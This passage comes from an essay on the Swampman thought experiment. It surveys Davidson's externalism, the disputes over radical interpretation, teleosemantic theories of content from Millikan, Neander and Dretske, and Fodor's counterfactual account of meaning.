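In later work Davidson added a second requirement, interaction with another person, to explain which of its many causes an utterance is about. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of someone watching television. The causes of what the viewer says include events at the surface of the eye, light in front of the screen, the screen itself, the cable box, the television station and ultimately the Big Bang. Davidson argued that if two people respond to something and also to each other's responses, their words are about the point where the two causal chains meet. He called this triangulation.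 Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, reads Davidson as making a single argument in two steps, first that causes help to determine meaning, and then triangulation, which is supposed to explain which causes do so.

It isn't clear that triangulation selects the right cause. Ludwig observes that two people on a sofa in front of a television share many causes, and that the nearest one they share is the light in front of the screen, which is not what they are talking about. But if Davidson is right that thought requires triangulation, Swampman needs company as well as time to start thinking.

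### Davidson's own mistake about arthritis

Although triangulation makes language social, Davidson did not accept Burge's view that a community's usage fixes what its members believe. He discussed the arthritis argument using a mistake of his own. He had believed that arthritis was an inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits, and did not know that gout counts as arthritis. When a doctor wrongly told him that he had gout, he believed that he had gout but not that he had arthritis. On Burge's account, Davidson falsely believed that gout is not a form of arthritis. In a community that used "arthritis" only for inflammation caused by calcium deposits, a physically identical Davidson would have had a different belief, and it would have been true.

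Part of Davidson's objection was that, if Burge were right, people would be wrong about their own beliefs whenever they half understood a word. He also disputed the way Burge describes such beliefs. Suppose Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits, while his friend Arthur knows what arthritis is, and both tell Smith that Carl has arthritis. According to Davidson, Burge must say that the two men mean the same thing and express the same belief. But if Smith telephones a doctor who is trying to make a diagnosis and says only that both men believe Carl has arthritis, the doctor may be misled. A careful Smith would add Davidson's view about calcium deposits. Davidson takes the need for this addition to show that the simple report was not quite right.

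Burge could reply that the report is correct but misleading. Davidson anticipates this and answers that the content of one belief depends on the contents of others, so no simple rule can assign contents to beliefs one at a time. But it is hard to say which other beliefs matter. If they all did, hardly any two people would share a belief about arthritis. Verheggen explains that Davidson did not think they all did. Someone's belief that rabbits have four legs may be central to what "rabbit" means for that person, while the belief that rabbits make delicious dinners may not be. But Davidson thought there was no principled way to separate the beliefs that affect meaning from those that don't, which makes it hard for him to insist that his belief about calcium is one that does. The telephone case shows that the doctor needs to know about the calcium belief, but it doesn't show that Burge's report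 is false.

Davidson has a better reply to Burge's point that people hold themselves to the community's standards for using words. He agrees that they do, and that it is often reasonable to expect people to know what their words mean and to treat them as committed to things they did not realise they were saying. He also accepts that parents and good citizens encourage standard usage because it tends to help communication. But he thinks neither practice determines what a speaker had in mind. Speakers who want to be understood must give their hearers enough clues to work out what they mean, and Davidson thinks nobody can mean something by a word that others could not work out. He thinks meaning has to be social in this sense, which does not require people to use words as their neighbours do.

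Davidson's view therefore seems to imply that Burge's two patients mean the same thing by "arthritis". They have had the same ailments and heard the same sounds, so nothing in their own interactions with the world gives their words different contents. Davidson and Burge are both externalists, but they disagree about which duplicates have different thoughts.

### Acquiring a history

Davidson thought that Swampman could eventually have thoughts. In the same footnote that mentions Stich, he denies suggesting that an accidentally or artificially created object could not think. Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history, after which it would make sense to say that he was speaking of, remembering or thinking of things in the world. Some philosophers who tie content to evolutionary history deny that Swampman could come to have thoughts even in this way.

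The footnote doesn't specify how much time Swampman needs, but Davidson's other views suggest roughly what would happen.

In his first minute, Swampman might look at a tree and say "tree". A tree has caused him to use the word, but a single use is not enough, because Davidson's externalism concerns the *typical* causes of an utterance. Verheggen illustrates this with "Gavagai", W. V. Quine's invented word from an unknown language. Someone who hears it once, as a rabbit runs past, cannot tell whether it means "rabbit", "something furry" or "something cute". Swampman has never used "tree" before, so he has no earlier uses that could settle what the word means. If he says "I grew up on Staten Island", which was true of Davidson, he isn't expressing a false belief about his childhood, because he has no beliefs.

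After a month, Swampman has walked past many houses, drunk water and talked about both with people who were looking at the same things. "House", "water" and "tree" should be among the first of his words to gain a meaning. He can also recognise Davidson's friends, because he has now met them. Words like "Ethiopia" and "arthritis" would probably come later, through conversation and reading that rely on words he already understands.

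Swampman's words couldn't become meaningful one at a time, however, because Davidson thinks a word's meaning depends on how the speaker uses many others. A whole group of words would have to become meaningful more or less together. Davidson faced the same problem with infants. By his own summary, "The Emergence of Thought" argues that we have no vocabulary for describing the early stages of a child's development from a mind without concepts to one with beliefs. We may have no good way to describe Swampman in his second week either.

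After ten years of ordinary life, almost all of Swampman's words mean what they mean for other English speakers. He can remember those years, but he still can't remember Davidson's childhood. When he says that he grew up on Staten Island, he now has a belief, and it is false.

Some theories that count history as relevant would order these words differently. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* describes a second duplicate of Davidson, who appears 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet. He can never encounter a toaster, but the paper suggests that he could think about toasters straight away, because what makes something a toaster is mainly its function. He could not think about Memphis or Hilary Putnam. Even the Swampman who appears on Earth would have difficulty with names. He would assume that his use of "Putnam" derived from Putnam, and since it doesn't, his first few uses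 of the name may count as mistakes.

Davidson's footnote also raises a problem for his own account. Swampman used "house" perfectly from the start, so his habits with the word need not change during the month in which it supposedly gains a meaning. It is therefore unclear what the houses he sees contribute. In one passage Davidson emphasises the dispositions that causal interactions *set up*. Lightning set up Swampman's dispositions, and the houses he sees later only trigger them. If the way a disposition began is what matters, even ten years of talking about houses may not give his word a meaning. In another passage, Davidson writes that whatever speakers regularly apply their words to gives those words their meaning. This fits the footnote better, but it only requires Swampman to keep using his words for a while, without learning anything. It is then hard to see why so modest a history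 should make the difference between having a mind and not having one.

### The sunburn analogy

Davidson's main aim in the address was to show that externalism does not threaten people's knowledge of their own thoughts. He therefore had to answer the argument that a thought cannot be wholly in the head if its identity depends partly on things outside the head. Davidson compares this to arguing that sunburn isn't a condition of the skin because it requires the sun. Two people's skin could be in exactly the same condition, though the sun burned one of them and something else burned the other. Only the first is sunburnt, because a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. To cover both cases, Davidson offers the word "sunnishburn", for a condition just like sunburn except that the sun may or may not have been involved.

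Davidson makes the same point about his paternal grandfather, who could have existed without him. But nobody could correctly describe the man as Davidson's grandfather unless Davidson existed. In the same way, a thought can be identical with an event in the brain, even though describing it as a thought about the moon requires a connection to the moon. If so, Davidson and Swampman could have brain states that match in every physical detail, but only Davidson's would be thoughts.

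Leclerc objects that sunburned skin isn't about anything, whereas a thought about the moon is by its nature related to something else. This difference is real, but the analogy still holds. Davidson only needs an example of something inside the body that fits a description because of its outside cause, and sunburn is one.

Burge's more serious objection is that a particular thought could not have had a different content and still been that same thought, whereas the brain event that accompanies it could have occurred in different surroundings. If both claims are true, the thought and the brain event are not identical. Davidson accepts that events with different contents must be different events, but he replies that the thoughts of two duplicates *are* different events, occurring in separate bodies with different causal histories. This deals with pairs of duplicates, but Burge's argument is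 about whether a single brain event could have had another content. Davidson says that Burge would need much stronger assumptions about which features are essential to an event. Without an agreed way of deciding what is essential to a brain event, neither side seems able to prove its point.

The analogy also doesn't show that beliefs are like sunburn. An internalist will say they are more like cancer, which is the same disease whether or not radiation caused it.

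Leclerc asks how we can explain Swampman's behaviour as he comes out of the swamp if he cannot have the attitudes that would normally explain it. Physical causes explain his movements, just as they would have explained Davidson's. But Davidson also held that people's beliefs and desires cause their actions. Davidson would have walked home because he wanted to get there and believed that it was this way. Swampman makes the same movements without wanting or believing anything, so strictly speaking he isn't performing an action, which is hard to accept about someone who appears to be chatting with friends.

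*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that Swampman would not behave like Davidson at all. He appears in a different part of the swamp, so everything his brain registers about his position is wrong, and he has had no time to experience a present. The paper suggests that he would be hopelessly confused and perhaps permanently insane. It replies to the objection that Davidson would have been equally disoriented if the lightning had knocked him unconscious and thrown him to the same spot by saying that Swampman's sudden creation makes his case much worse. But if Swampman's brain is in the same state as that of a man who has just woken up there, it is hard to see why he would recover more slowly.

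### Swampman and the radical interpreter

The articles that Swampman seems to write are about radical interpretation, Davidson's theory of how we could understand a speaker from scratch. Many of Davidson's readers think this theory implies that Swampman does have thoughts, contrary to Davidson's conclusion.

A radical interpreter begins without knowing what any of the speaker's words mean, or much about what the speaker believes. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, explain how the interpreter proceeds. Davidson assumes that behaviour reveals which sentences a speaker holds true. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what they take it to mean and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter has one piece of evidence and two unknowns. To get started, the interpreter applies the principle of charity and assumes that the speaker's beliefs about the surroundings are mostly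 true. From observations of the form

*The speaker holds sentence s true at time t if and only if p*

the interpreter can then tentatively infer

*For any speaker x of this language and any time t, s is true for x at t if and only if p.*

If the speaker holds "Gavagai" true when, and only when, a rabbit is nearby, the interpreter guesses that the sentence is true if and only if a rabbit is nearby, and that the speaker believes one is nearby when holding it true. Later observations may overturn the guess. The interpreter aims to build a theory that shows how the words in any sentence determine the conditions under which it is true.

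Davidson did not intend this only as a description of how to find out what people mean. As Lepore and Ludwig put it, he took the interpreter's position to be basic, so that whatever an interpreter has to assume about speakers is part of what it is to be a speaker. Swampman then presents a problem:

1. What speakers mean is what a radical interpreter could discover.
2. A radical interpreter needs to know only how speakers are disposed to respond to their surroundings, and not how they came to respond that way.
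3. Swampman has the same dispositions as Davidson.
4. So an interpreter would find that Swampman means what Davidson would have meant, and Swampman does mean it.

According to *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig argued in their 2005 book on Davidson that his verdict on Swampman does not follow from the rest of his philosophy. They considered whether he could add a requirement that speakers have the right history. They replied that this requirement would need independent justification, because it does not follow from what makes someone a rational agent, and that adding it would undercut the idea that the interpreter's standpoint is basic.

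Ludwig later developed the point with his own example of a chance duplicate. Robin forms by a quantum fluke from sand, sea water and coconuts, and wakes up alone on a desert island. She appears to build a shelter, to carve a face on a coconut and to be disappointed when a blackberry bush has no berries left. She arranges rocks on the beach to spell "HELP". All this obviously fits the interpretation we would use for her original if someone had moved that person to the island overnight. The interpreter would have to make some adjustments. Some of Robin's sentences would be neither true nor false, because they contain words that refer directly to particular things, and such words need a history she lacks.

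Ludwig then asks whether company would make a difference, as it should if thought requires triangulation. He adds Friday, who formed on the other side of the island as a duplicate of the original's best friend. The two meet and seem to argue about whether they have visited a certain bush before. If Robin's behaviour when she was alone was not enough to give her thoughts, Ludwig doesn't see what the apparent argument adds, since any strange reinterpretation that fitted each of them separately would also fit them together.

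Borgoni and Souza (2009), in *Davidson's Externalisms*, find a similar conflict. On Davidson's theory, interpreting a sound as speech already involves taking the speaker to have a mind, so anyone who successfully interprets Swampman cannot doubt that he has one. Yet Davidson says that everyone who interprets Swampman is wrong. Borgoni and Souza suggest this may be one reason Davidson came to dislike the example. In 1999 he wrote, "I regret these sorties into science fiction".

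Verheggen defends Davidson's consistency, arguing that his externalism was historical from the start. In 1991 Davidson wrote that a history of causal interactions with the environment partly determines what we think and say, and added that he had been insisting on something like this for thirty years. This is good evidence of how he understood his own theory, but it doesn't explain why an interpreter should care about Swampman's past when the interpretation works well without it.

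Davidson could perhaps reject the second premise. An interpreter can learn about a speaker's past, and someone standing in the swamp could have watched Swampman appear. Interpretation also takes a long time. By the time an interpreter has heard Swampman use "house" in enough situations to be confident of what it means, Swampman has a history with houses. The conflict may then concern only his earliest words.

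*Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* argues that interpreters read later usage back into what someone said earlier, because they prefer to assume that a speaker's meanings stay constant. On this view, Swampman means water by "water" immediately, since he will go on to use the word for water. But if a second bolt of lightning destroys him after one minute, it is unclear which future should determine what he meant. If it is his actual future, his words meant nothing, although they would have meant something had he survived. If it is the future we would have expected, what he meant depends entirely on his dispositions and not on his history.

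Goldberg (2012), in *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning*, thinks the conflict goes deeper than Lepore and Ludwig realised. In his view, Davidson has two incompatible accounts of meaning, both of which tie what words mean to how a suitable person responds to them. Davidson's account of radical interpretation relies on how someone *could* respond, while his treatment of Swampman relies on how someone *did* respond. The two accounts give the same results for Davidson, because he had both the dispositions to respond and a history of responding. Swampman has only the dispositions, so the accounts give different results for him and Davidson has to choose between them.

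To keep his verdict, Davidson would need a reason independent of radical interpretation for preferring actual past responses, and the moon example does not provide one. Ludwig suggests that Davidson would lose very little by choosing the other way. He could still maintain that a thinker must be *capable* of speaking to others and interpreting them, and would give up only the claim that the thinker has actually done so. Swampman would then have thoughts from the beginning, though he still could not remember the house.

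## Biological function as the source of content

Davidson's account of interpretation gave him no reason to think that a thinker's past matters, but biology may supply one. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist today partly as a result of what earlier hearts did. Teleosemantic theories explain content by functions of this kind. If they are right, Swampman lacks thoughts because he lacks the history that such functions require, and for the same reason the organ in his chest does not have the function of pumping blood.

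### Why functions?

The simplest causal theory of content is that a brain state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem with the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper has caused the state that cats usually cause, so the theory implies that the state represents cats *or crumpled paper* and that the person has made no mistake. To allow for the mistake, a theory of content has to say that the state represents only cats.

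Biological functions can be a source of content because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. On the usual account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured traits of that type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. By contrast, a thing has a disposition only if it would produce the effect, and Swampman has all of Davidson's dispositions.

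### The frog's fly detector

When a small, dark object moves across a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's visual system fire and its tongue shoots out. Millikan and Karen Neander think that past selection gives the firing its content, but they disagree about what the content is.

Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, states the general rule roughly as follows:

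*A state R that prompts behaviour B has the content C if and only if C is the condition under which B will fulfil the function of the system that uses R.*

Here the user is the frog's prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the firing means that there is frog food there. The signal need not have been reliable, as long as food was there often enough for snapping to benefit the frogs overall. The rule also covers signals between animals. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, apply it to the honeybee's dance, which represents the location the watching bees must reach to perform their function.

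For Neander, the content of a signal depends instead on which causes selection favoured the system that produces it for responding to. Ancestral frogs' eyes and brains responded to small, dark, moving things but not to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On Neander's account, the firing therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing". The frog's visual system also responded to the light reflected from flies, so she adds a condition to stop the firing from representing light. The condition is met by the object because selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

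Suppose someone flicks a dark, inedible pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. On Millikan's account, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as food, while on Neander's it has correctly represented a small, dark, moving thing. Neander's account still allows for errors, such as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand and even their own limbs.

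Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu in 1992 to challenge Millikan's account. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account, the state that red things cause in a kimu represents the absence of snorf, though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them to get near a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's account, the state represents red, which is the more natural answer.

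Neander's view seems better for perception but is hard to extend further, because people can think about things that have never caused their thoughts, such as tomorrow. Accounts that start from how a state is used have more to offer here. In an example of Papineau's, a hungry person goes to the fridge. Selection favoured the desire for food because it led people to get food. The belief that sends the person to the fridge is true if going there would satisfy the desire, so its content is that there is food in the fridge. Nobody has yet shown how to extend this account to beliefs about democracy or quarks, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rival naturalistic theories haven't explained such beliefs either.

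### A double with no ancestors

In 1984, three years before Davidson's address appeared in print, Millikan imagined randomly moving molecules coming together to form the reader's exact physical double. She held that the double would have no beliefs, intentions, fears or hopes, because "the evolutionary history of the being would be wrong". Christopher Boorse had used a similar case in 1976 to argue against historical theories of function. He imagined a population of rabbits that comes into existence by accident, and claimed that we could still say what their parts were for.

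Teleosemanticists reach Millikan's verdict by an argument that has roughly this form:

1. A state has content only if some standard settles when it is correct and when it is an error.
2. That standard comes from functions, and functions come from a history of selection.
3. Nothing in a chance duplicate has such a history.
4. So nothing in a chance duplicate has content.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, shows how much the second premise implies by imagining that he has a heart attack just as a chance duplicate of him appears, gripping its chest in the same way. On that premise, something is wrong with Lalor but not with the duplicate, because the thing in its chest was never supposed to pump. Millikan likewise thinks that Swampman's brain is no more for thinking than for making soup. She holds that an activity that serves no purpose is not thinking, just as an organ that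 focuses light for no purpose is not an eye.

Anyone who thinks the duplicate needs a doctor will want to reject the second premise. Some philosophers reject it by defining a part's function as what it contributes to the organism's flourishing now, whatever its past. On this view, the duplicate's heart has a function and is failing to perform it. Papineau defends the historical view but accepts that these rival accounts can explain present behaviour just as well. Millikan disagrees, and argues that present dispositions cannot determine what a thought is about.

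### Two missing histories

Millikan distinguishes two histories that Swampman lacks. One is the history of a lineage, in which selection produced brains that can learn about individual people. The other is a person's own history, in which, for example, meeting his wife helped to cause a man's disposition to think about her. Davidson based his verdict on personal history, while Millikan was more concerned with the history of the lineage. She thinks reference requires both, because the lineage's history determines how a person's own encounters settle what their thoughts are about.

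A person can have an evolutionary history without a history of learning, or the reverse. If severe electric shocks had produced all of someone's neural connections, that person would have ordinary ancestors but would have learned nothing. After ten years in Davidson's house, Swampman would have plenty of experience but no ancestors. Davidson thought Swampman would have thoughts by then. According to Lalor, Neander thought Swampman could at best "replica-learn", and so acquire replica-beliefs, because real learning has to start from perceptual systems that already have functions.

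Other teleosemanticists treat learning as an independent source of functions, since trial and error, like evolution, preserves what works. In *Monsters Among Us*, Schroeder describes how Swampman might then acquire a mind piece by piece. If he stumbles, his brain may adopt a better way of attending to the ground, and the mechanism responsible would gain a function, while his language areas would still have none. If little happened to him, he could go for hours or days without a mind.

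Lalor thinks a single act could be enough to give a duplicate's states content. Suppose Lalor is about to shoo away a fly when his duplicate appears, and both raise a hand. If there is also a fly near the duplicate, the duplicate will follow it with its eyes and keep waving; otherwise it will stop. Lalor claims that once the duplicate is tracking a fly, the states that control its hand are about the fly, because their fit with the surroundings explains why they persist. This standard seems too lenient. The duplicate keeps waving because the fly keeps stimulating it, but it has not yet kept any response *because* the response worked.

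Learning can't be the only source of functions either. Schroeder imagines a baby born, by chance, with the part of her brain that handles sound already wired like an adult's. It works perfectly, so learning never has to select one arrangement over another. If brain states got their functions only from learning, she would never represent sounds, even though she would behave just like other people who hear.

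Theories that rely on lineage alone have trouble explaining some real animals. Schroeder describes experiments in which surgeons redirected the optic nerves of infant ferrets and hamsters to brain regions that normally handle hearing or touch. The cortex beyond those regions developed a map of the retina, and the animals behaved as though they could see, if poorly. A ferret's auditory cortex evolved to respond to sound. If inherited function alone fixed content, the rewired cortex would still represent sounds, and the ferret would not really see.

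On Millikan's account, the mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, so a particular chameleon's skin can have the new function of being a shade that no chameleon has been before. Perhaps the cortex has a similarly general function of adapting to whatever input reaches it. Schroeder replies that evolution never favoured reorganisation as drastic as the ferret's. The obvious solution is that the ferret's own experience gave its cortex a new function, but then it is harder to explain why experience couldn't do the same for Swampman. A follower of Neander would have to say that the ferret inherited its capacity to learn and Swampman did not, even though his brain changes in the same ways.

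### Is Swampman the same kind of thing as a human being?

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan tries to show that the dispute over whether to call Swampman a thinker is about more than words, even though he behaves exactly as a thinker does. She does this by asking what a science of psychology could cover.

She calls a group a *real kind* if studying some of its members reliably teaches us about the others, and if there is a good reason why it does. For gold, the reason is a shared inner structure. That can't be the reason for frogs, because hardly any gene is the same in every frog. Frogs are alike because their genes are copies from a common stock and selection keeps removing harmful mutations, so a student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one. Human beings form a real kind in the same way, and human psychology is about the members of that kind.

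When he is created, Swampman forms a real kind with Davidson because their inner structures are identical. Someone who examined Swampman could infer that Davidson speaks French with an accent and could be persuaded to play the piano. Davidson also belongs to a real kind with the rest of us, but it is a different kind, so it doesn't follow that Swampman belongs to a real kind with us.

Millikan tests this with an argument about salivation. Humans generally have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, and if he does, Swampman probably does too. So Swampman probably has the reflex because humans generally have it. Millikan accepts the logic but points out that this "because" is not causal. Swampman salivates only because he happens to match one particular human, and nothing about humans in general caused him to do so.

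Millikan argues that humans and swamp people don't together form a wider kind. Lightning that could produce a replica of a human could equally produce anything intermediate between a human and an elephant, or a human and the Eiffel Tower, so the wider kind would have no natural boundary short of *physical object*. She also thinks it wouldn't help to define the group by how its members' brains are organised. Some facts about the members would follow logically from the definition, but studying a few of them would reveal nothing further about the rest.

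If we grant this account of kinds, Millikan has shown that evidence about human beings is not evidence about creatures that arise by chance. A psychologist who met an unfamiliar swamp creature could not assume that it forgot things at the usual rate or was subject to the usual illusions. But this doesn't show that the creature has no thoughts. Intelligent aliens that evolved on another planet would share no ancestors with us, so human psychology would not automatically apply to them either. But by Millikan's own theory, their brains would have functions and their states could have content. To deny that Swampman thinks, she still needs the separate argument that content requires functions and functions require history.

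Papineau has a version of the argument that allows aliens to have representations. He treats representation as a kind whose members evolved independently many times, with eyes alone appearing dozens of times. Animals' representational systems nevertheless tend to share features. For example, they identify an object from different angles and in different lights, and conditioning fine-tunes them. Papineau argues that similar selective pressures explain why these features occur together, and that a history of such selection is therefore essential to representation. Peter Schulte had objected that a state's inner properties explain what it does now, whatever its past. Papineau replies that inner properties may explain how each system works, but not why so many separate systems are alike.

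That may be true, but an opponent can accept it and still deny that history is part of what representation *is*. Papineau says that history might not add much to our understanding of how representation operates today. If so, it is odd that history alone should determine whether a creature represents the water around it.

### What copying passes on

Everything so far concerns a duplicate that arises by chance. Millikan's theory has a very different consequence for a duplicate that someone makes from an original, because in her 1984 book she explains functions by copying. She starts from what she calls reproductively established families, which are groups of items that are alike because the later ones are reproductions of earlier ones. Schroeder quotes her definition. Slightly simplified, a member of such a family has the function F if:

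1. some of its ancestors, meaning the earlier items from which it descends, did F;
2. they did F partly because they had a certain character C, and in the surrounding population, which included things without C, having C went together with doing F;
3. this correlation helps to explain why the item exists, either by directly causing its reproduction or by explaining why its family spread.

A newborn baby's heart meets all three conditions. Earlier hearts pumped blood. They did so because of their structure, and organs without that structure did not pump as well. This helps explain why animals with hearts flourished, and so why this heart exists. Its function is to pump even if a defect prevents it from ever pumping.

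Swampman's heart fails the first condition because it has no ancestors. It is exactly like Davidson's heart but is not a copy of it. Papineau makes a similar point about books. All copies of *Moby-Dick* have the same words because they derive from one original. If spilled ink happened to form the same words, the result would look the same but would not belong to that family of copies.

Suppose that a machine scans Davidson and builds a duplicate from the scan. The definition doesn't mention genes, so scanning and building seem to count as a form of reproduction. The new heart's ancestors would then be Davidson's heart and those that came before it. Their pumping helps explain why Davidson had a heart to copy, and so why the new one exists. The same is true of the brain mechanisms that form beliefs. If the machine also copies the results of learning, the duplicate inherits what Davidson gained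 from years of dealing with houses and friends. Unlike Swampman, it would have beliefs from its first moment, even though no examination could tell the two apart.

Whether the new heart has a function depends on how strictly we read the third condition. The machine would have copied a tumour as faithfully as a heart, so it didn't copy the heart because the heart pumps. If each copy had to be made because of what the original did, the new heart would have no function. But the definition also allows the correlation to explain why the *family* spread, and hence why the item exists. The new heart seems to qualify that way. The copied tumour doesn't, because tumours never spread through a population by doing something useful. This leaves open whether training could give functions to parts of a machine.

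*Teleosemantics and Swampman* reaches the same conclusion about Swampman with a different argument. It describes a machine that makes a mould of an object, shrinks the mould and produces a small plastic model. If someone puts in a hat, the result represents that hat, because the hat was its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. The paper argues that the cortex also builds models, with regularities in the environment as its templates. Swampman's brain models nothing because it has no templates.

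On this view, it is less obvious what a causal copy's brain would represent, because its immediate template is Davidson's brain, not his house. But it could presumably represent the house indirectly, just as a photocopy of a street map shows the streets even though the photocopier scanned only the original map.

### Dretske's car

Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Fred Dretske, who held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, tried in 1996 to make this easier to accept. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that randomly assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel. The replica, Twin-Tercel, is identical to the original molecule for molecule, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel in the tank. Dretske argues that the gauge isn't broken, even though our first reaction is to say it is, because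 nobody designed it to show the fuel level. If we ought to give up that reaction, he suggests, perhaps we ought to give up our first reaction to Swampman too.

Dretske is probably right about the gauge, but the example is not very close to Swampman. The gauge doesn't work, whereas Swampman's eyes and brain work as well as Davidson's did. If the needle on Twin-Tercel's gauge happened to move with the fuel level, a driver could rely on it as much as on any other gauge.

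A thing can also come to represent something through the way someone uses it now. In Schroeder's example, a person moves a salt shaker and a pepper shaker around a table to show how two cyclists crashed. The shakers represent the cyclists immediately, and stop doing so when the person puts them down. Schroeder suggests that teleosemanticists could look for something similar in the brain, where some mechanisms control others and keep them matched to the world. Functions that arise this way would not depend on history, so Swampman could have them. But the shakers represent the cyclists only because a person intends them to. Schroeder hopes that theories of feedback control can explain how mechanisms without intentions could do the same, but he leaves this open.

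### If Swampman can feel

The hardest objection to teleosemantics concerns sensation, and here the comparison with a car is no help at all. Many philosophers think that what a person consciously feels at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the problem that this creates:

1. Conscious sensations depend only on a creature's present internal state.
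2. So if Davidson was having a sensation of red when the lightning struck, Swampman has one too.
3. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it seems to him that he is seeing something red.
4. Its seeming to him that he is seeing something red is a state with content.
5. So Swampman has a state with content, although he has no history.

Dretske rejects the first premise, for reasons in his 1995 book that Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*. Dretske thinks experiences are representations. The senses have inherited functions of providing information, and the redness of an experience is the property that the experience represents something as having. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult standing in the same place, but only the adult, who has learned what trees are, believes that it is a tree. Experience therefore depends on the history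 of the lineage, and thought on the individual's learning. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing when he emerges from the swamp, so on this view he neither thinks nor feels.

This reply is consistent but very hard to accept. It implies that if Swampman put his hand in a fire, he would scream and pull it out without feeling any pain. He wouldn't come to feel pain by living longer, because learning couldn't give him ancestors. Schroeder reports that William Lycan also accepted that such creatures are possible, while Millikan, Neander and Papineau accepted only that duplicates could lack beliefs and desires.

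Dretske argues that sensations depend on more than what is in the head. According to Skokowski, Dretske claims that people need the concept of red to become aware that they are having an experience of red. Twin Earth cases suggest that a person's concepts depend partly on their surroundings, so Dretske concludes that the qualities of experience do too. But he also says that someone without the concept can still be aware of the colour red. The argument therefore gives us reason to doubt that Swampman could *notice* that he was having a sensation of red, but not that he was having one.

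Teleosemanticists who think Swampman is conscious have to reject a later premise. They could deny the third and say that he has a sensation of red without its seeming to him that he sees anything red, but it is hard to understand what such a sensation would be like. Or they could deny the fourth and say that the seeming is not true or false in the usual sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this fits the traditional idea that nobody can be mistaken about how things seem to them. But even if nobody can be wrong about how things seem, the way things seem can still misrepresent what is there, as when a white wall looks red under a red lamp.

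*Teleosemantics and Swampman* more generously grants that Swampman has perceptions, beliefs and desires, but denies that they have contents that could make them true or false. His inner states count as beliefs and desires because of how they work together to guide his behaviour. One of them happens to match the layout of Davidson's house, as a rock picked up on a hike might, and he can use it to find his way around. For convenience, we can say that he opened a door because he expected to see his mother, as long as we remember that we assigned this content ourselves.

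This explains why it is so natural to treat Swampman as a thinker, but it is less clear that it answers the objection. A belief without content is not a belief *that* anything is the case. Similarly, if how things seem to Swampman has no content, it is hard to say what makes something seem red to him and not green.

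## Present dispositions as the source of content

Jerry Fodor thought that Swampman needed no such allowances. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he argued that Swampman shares most of Davidson's thoughts from the start, for example that it is Wednesday, that water is wet and that radical interpretation is possible. No water has yet caused Swampman to say "water". But water *would* cause him to say it in situations much like his actual one, and for Fodor that is enough. "Swampman means water by 'water' for all that", he wrote, in a passage that *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes. Fodor's rule is roughly this:

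*A thought means whatever would cause it in nearby possible situations.*

A nearby possible situation is a way things could have gone that differs little from the way things are. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, contrast Fodor's rule with a causal one, on which a person's use of "dog" is about dogs because a dog actually caused it. On Fodor's rule, it is enough that the person would say "dog" if a dog were there.

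Fodor makes an exception for demonstrative thoughts, which need an actual cause, but this rules out very few of the thoughts Swampman could otherwise have. If he looks at a tree as he leaves the swamp and thinks "that is tall", the tree has caused his thought, so he can have it in his first second. But he can't think "that was a good party" about a party Davidson went to the week before, because the party had no effect on him.

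### Earth, Twin Earth and "my wife"

When Swampman appears on Earth, his word "water" means water immediately, even if a second bolt of lightning destroys him a minute later. Its meaning depends on what he would have said if he had come across water.

Suppose instead that the lightning strikes on Twin Earth and produces the same body there (ignoring, as usual, the water in it). The liquid in the nearby lakes is XYZ, so XYZ would cause this Swampman to say "water", and his word means XYZ. The two Swampmen have no past and are alike inside, so the difference in content comes entirely from their surroundings. Fodor is therefore still an externalist. He wrote that facts about what would happen also settle the Twin Earth cases.

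Brook and Stainton doubt that he can say this. A man from Earth would call XYZ "water" if someone gave him a glass of it, and his twin would call H2O "water". Their dispositions are the same, so Brook and Stainton conclude that the contents must be the same. They consider the reply that the man from Earth has a special disposition directed at H2O, but answer that a disposition must make some difference to what a person would be observed to do.

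However, Fodor doesn't need a special disposition. Two identical keys would open the same locks, but if one is in a town with no matching lock, only the other has a lock nearby that it can open. Similarly, the twins would respond to the same liquids in the same way, but they have different liquids nearby. This reply depends on counting only nearby situations, because if distant ones counted too, both men's "water" would mean *H2O or XYZ*.

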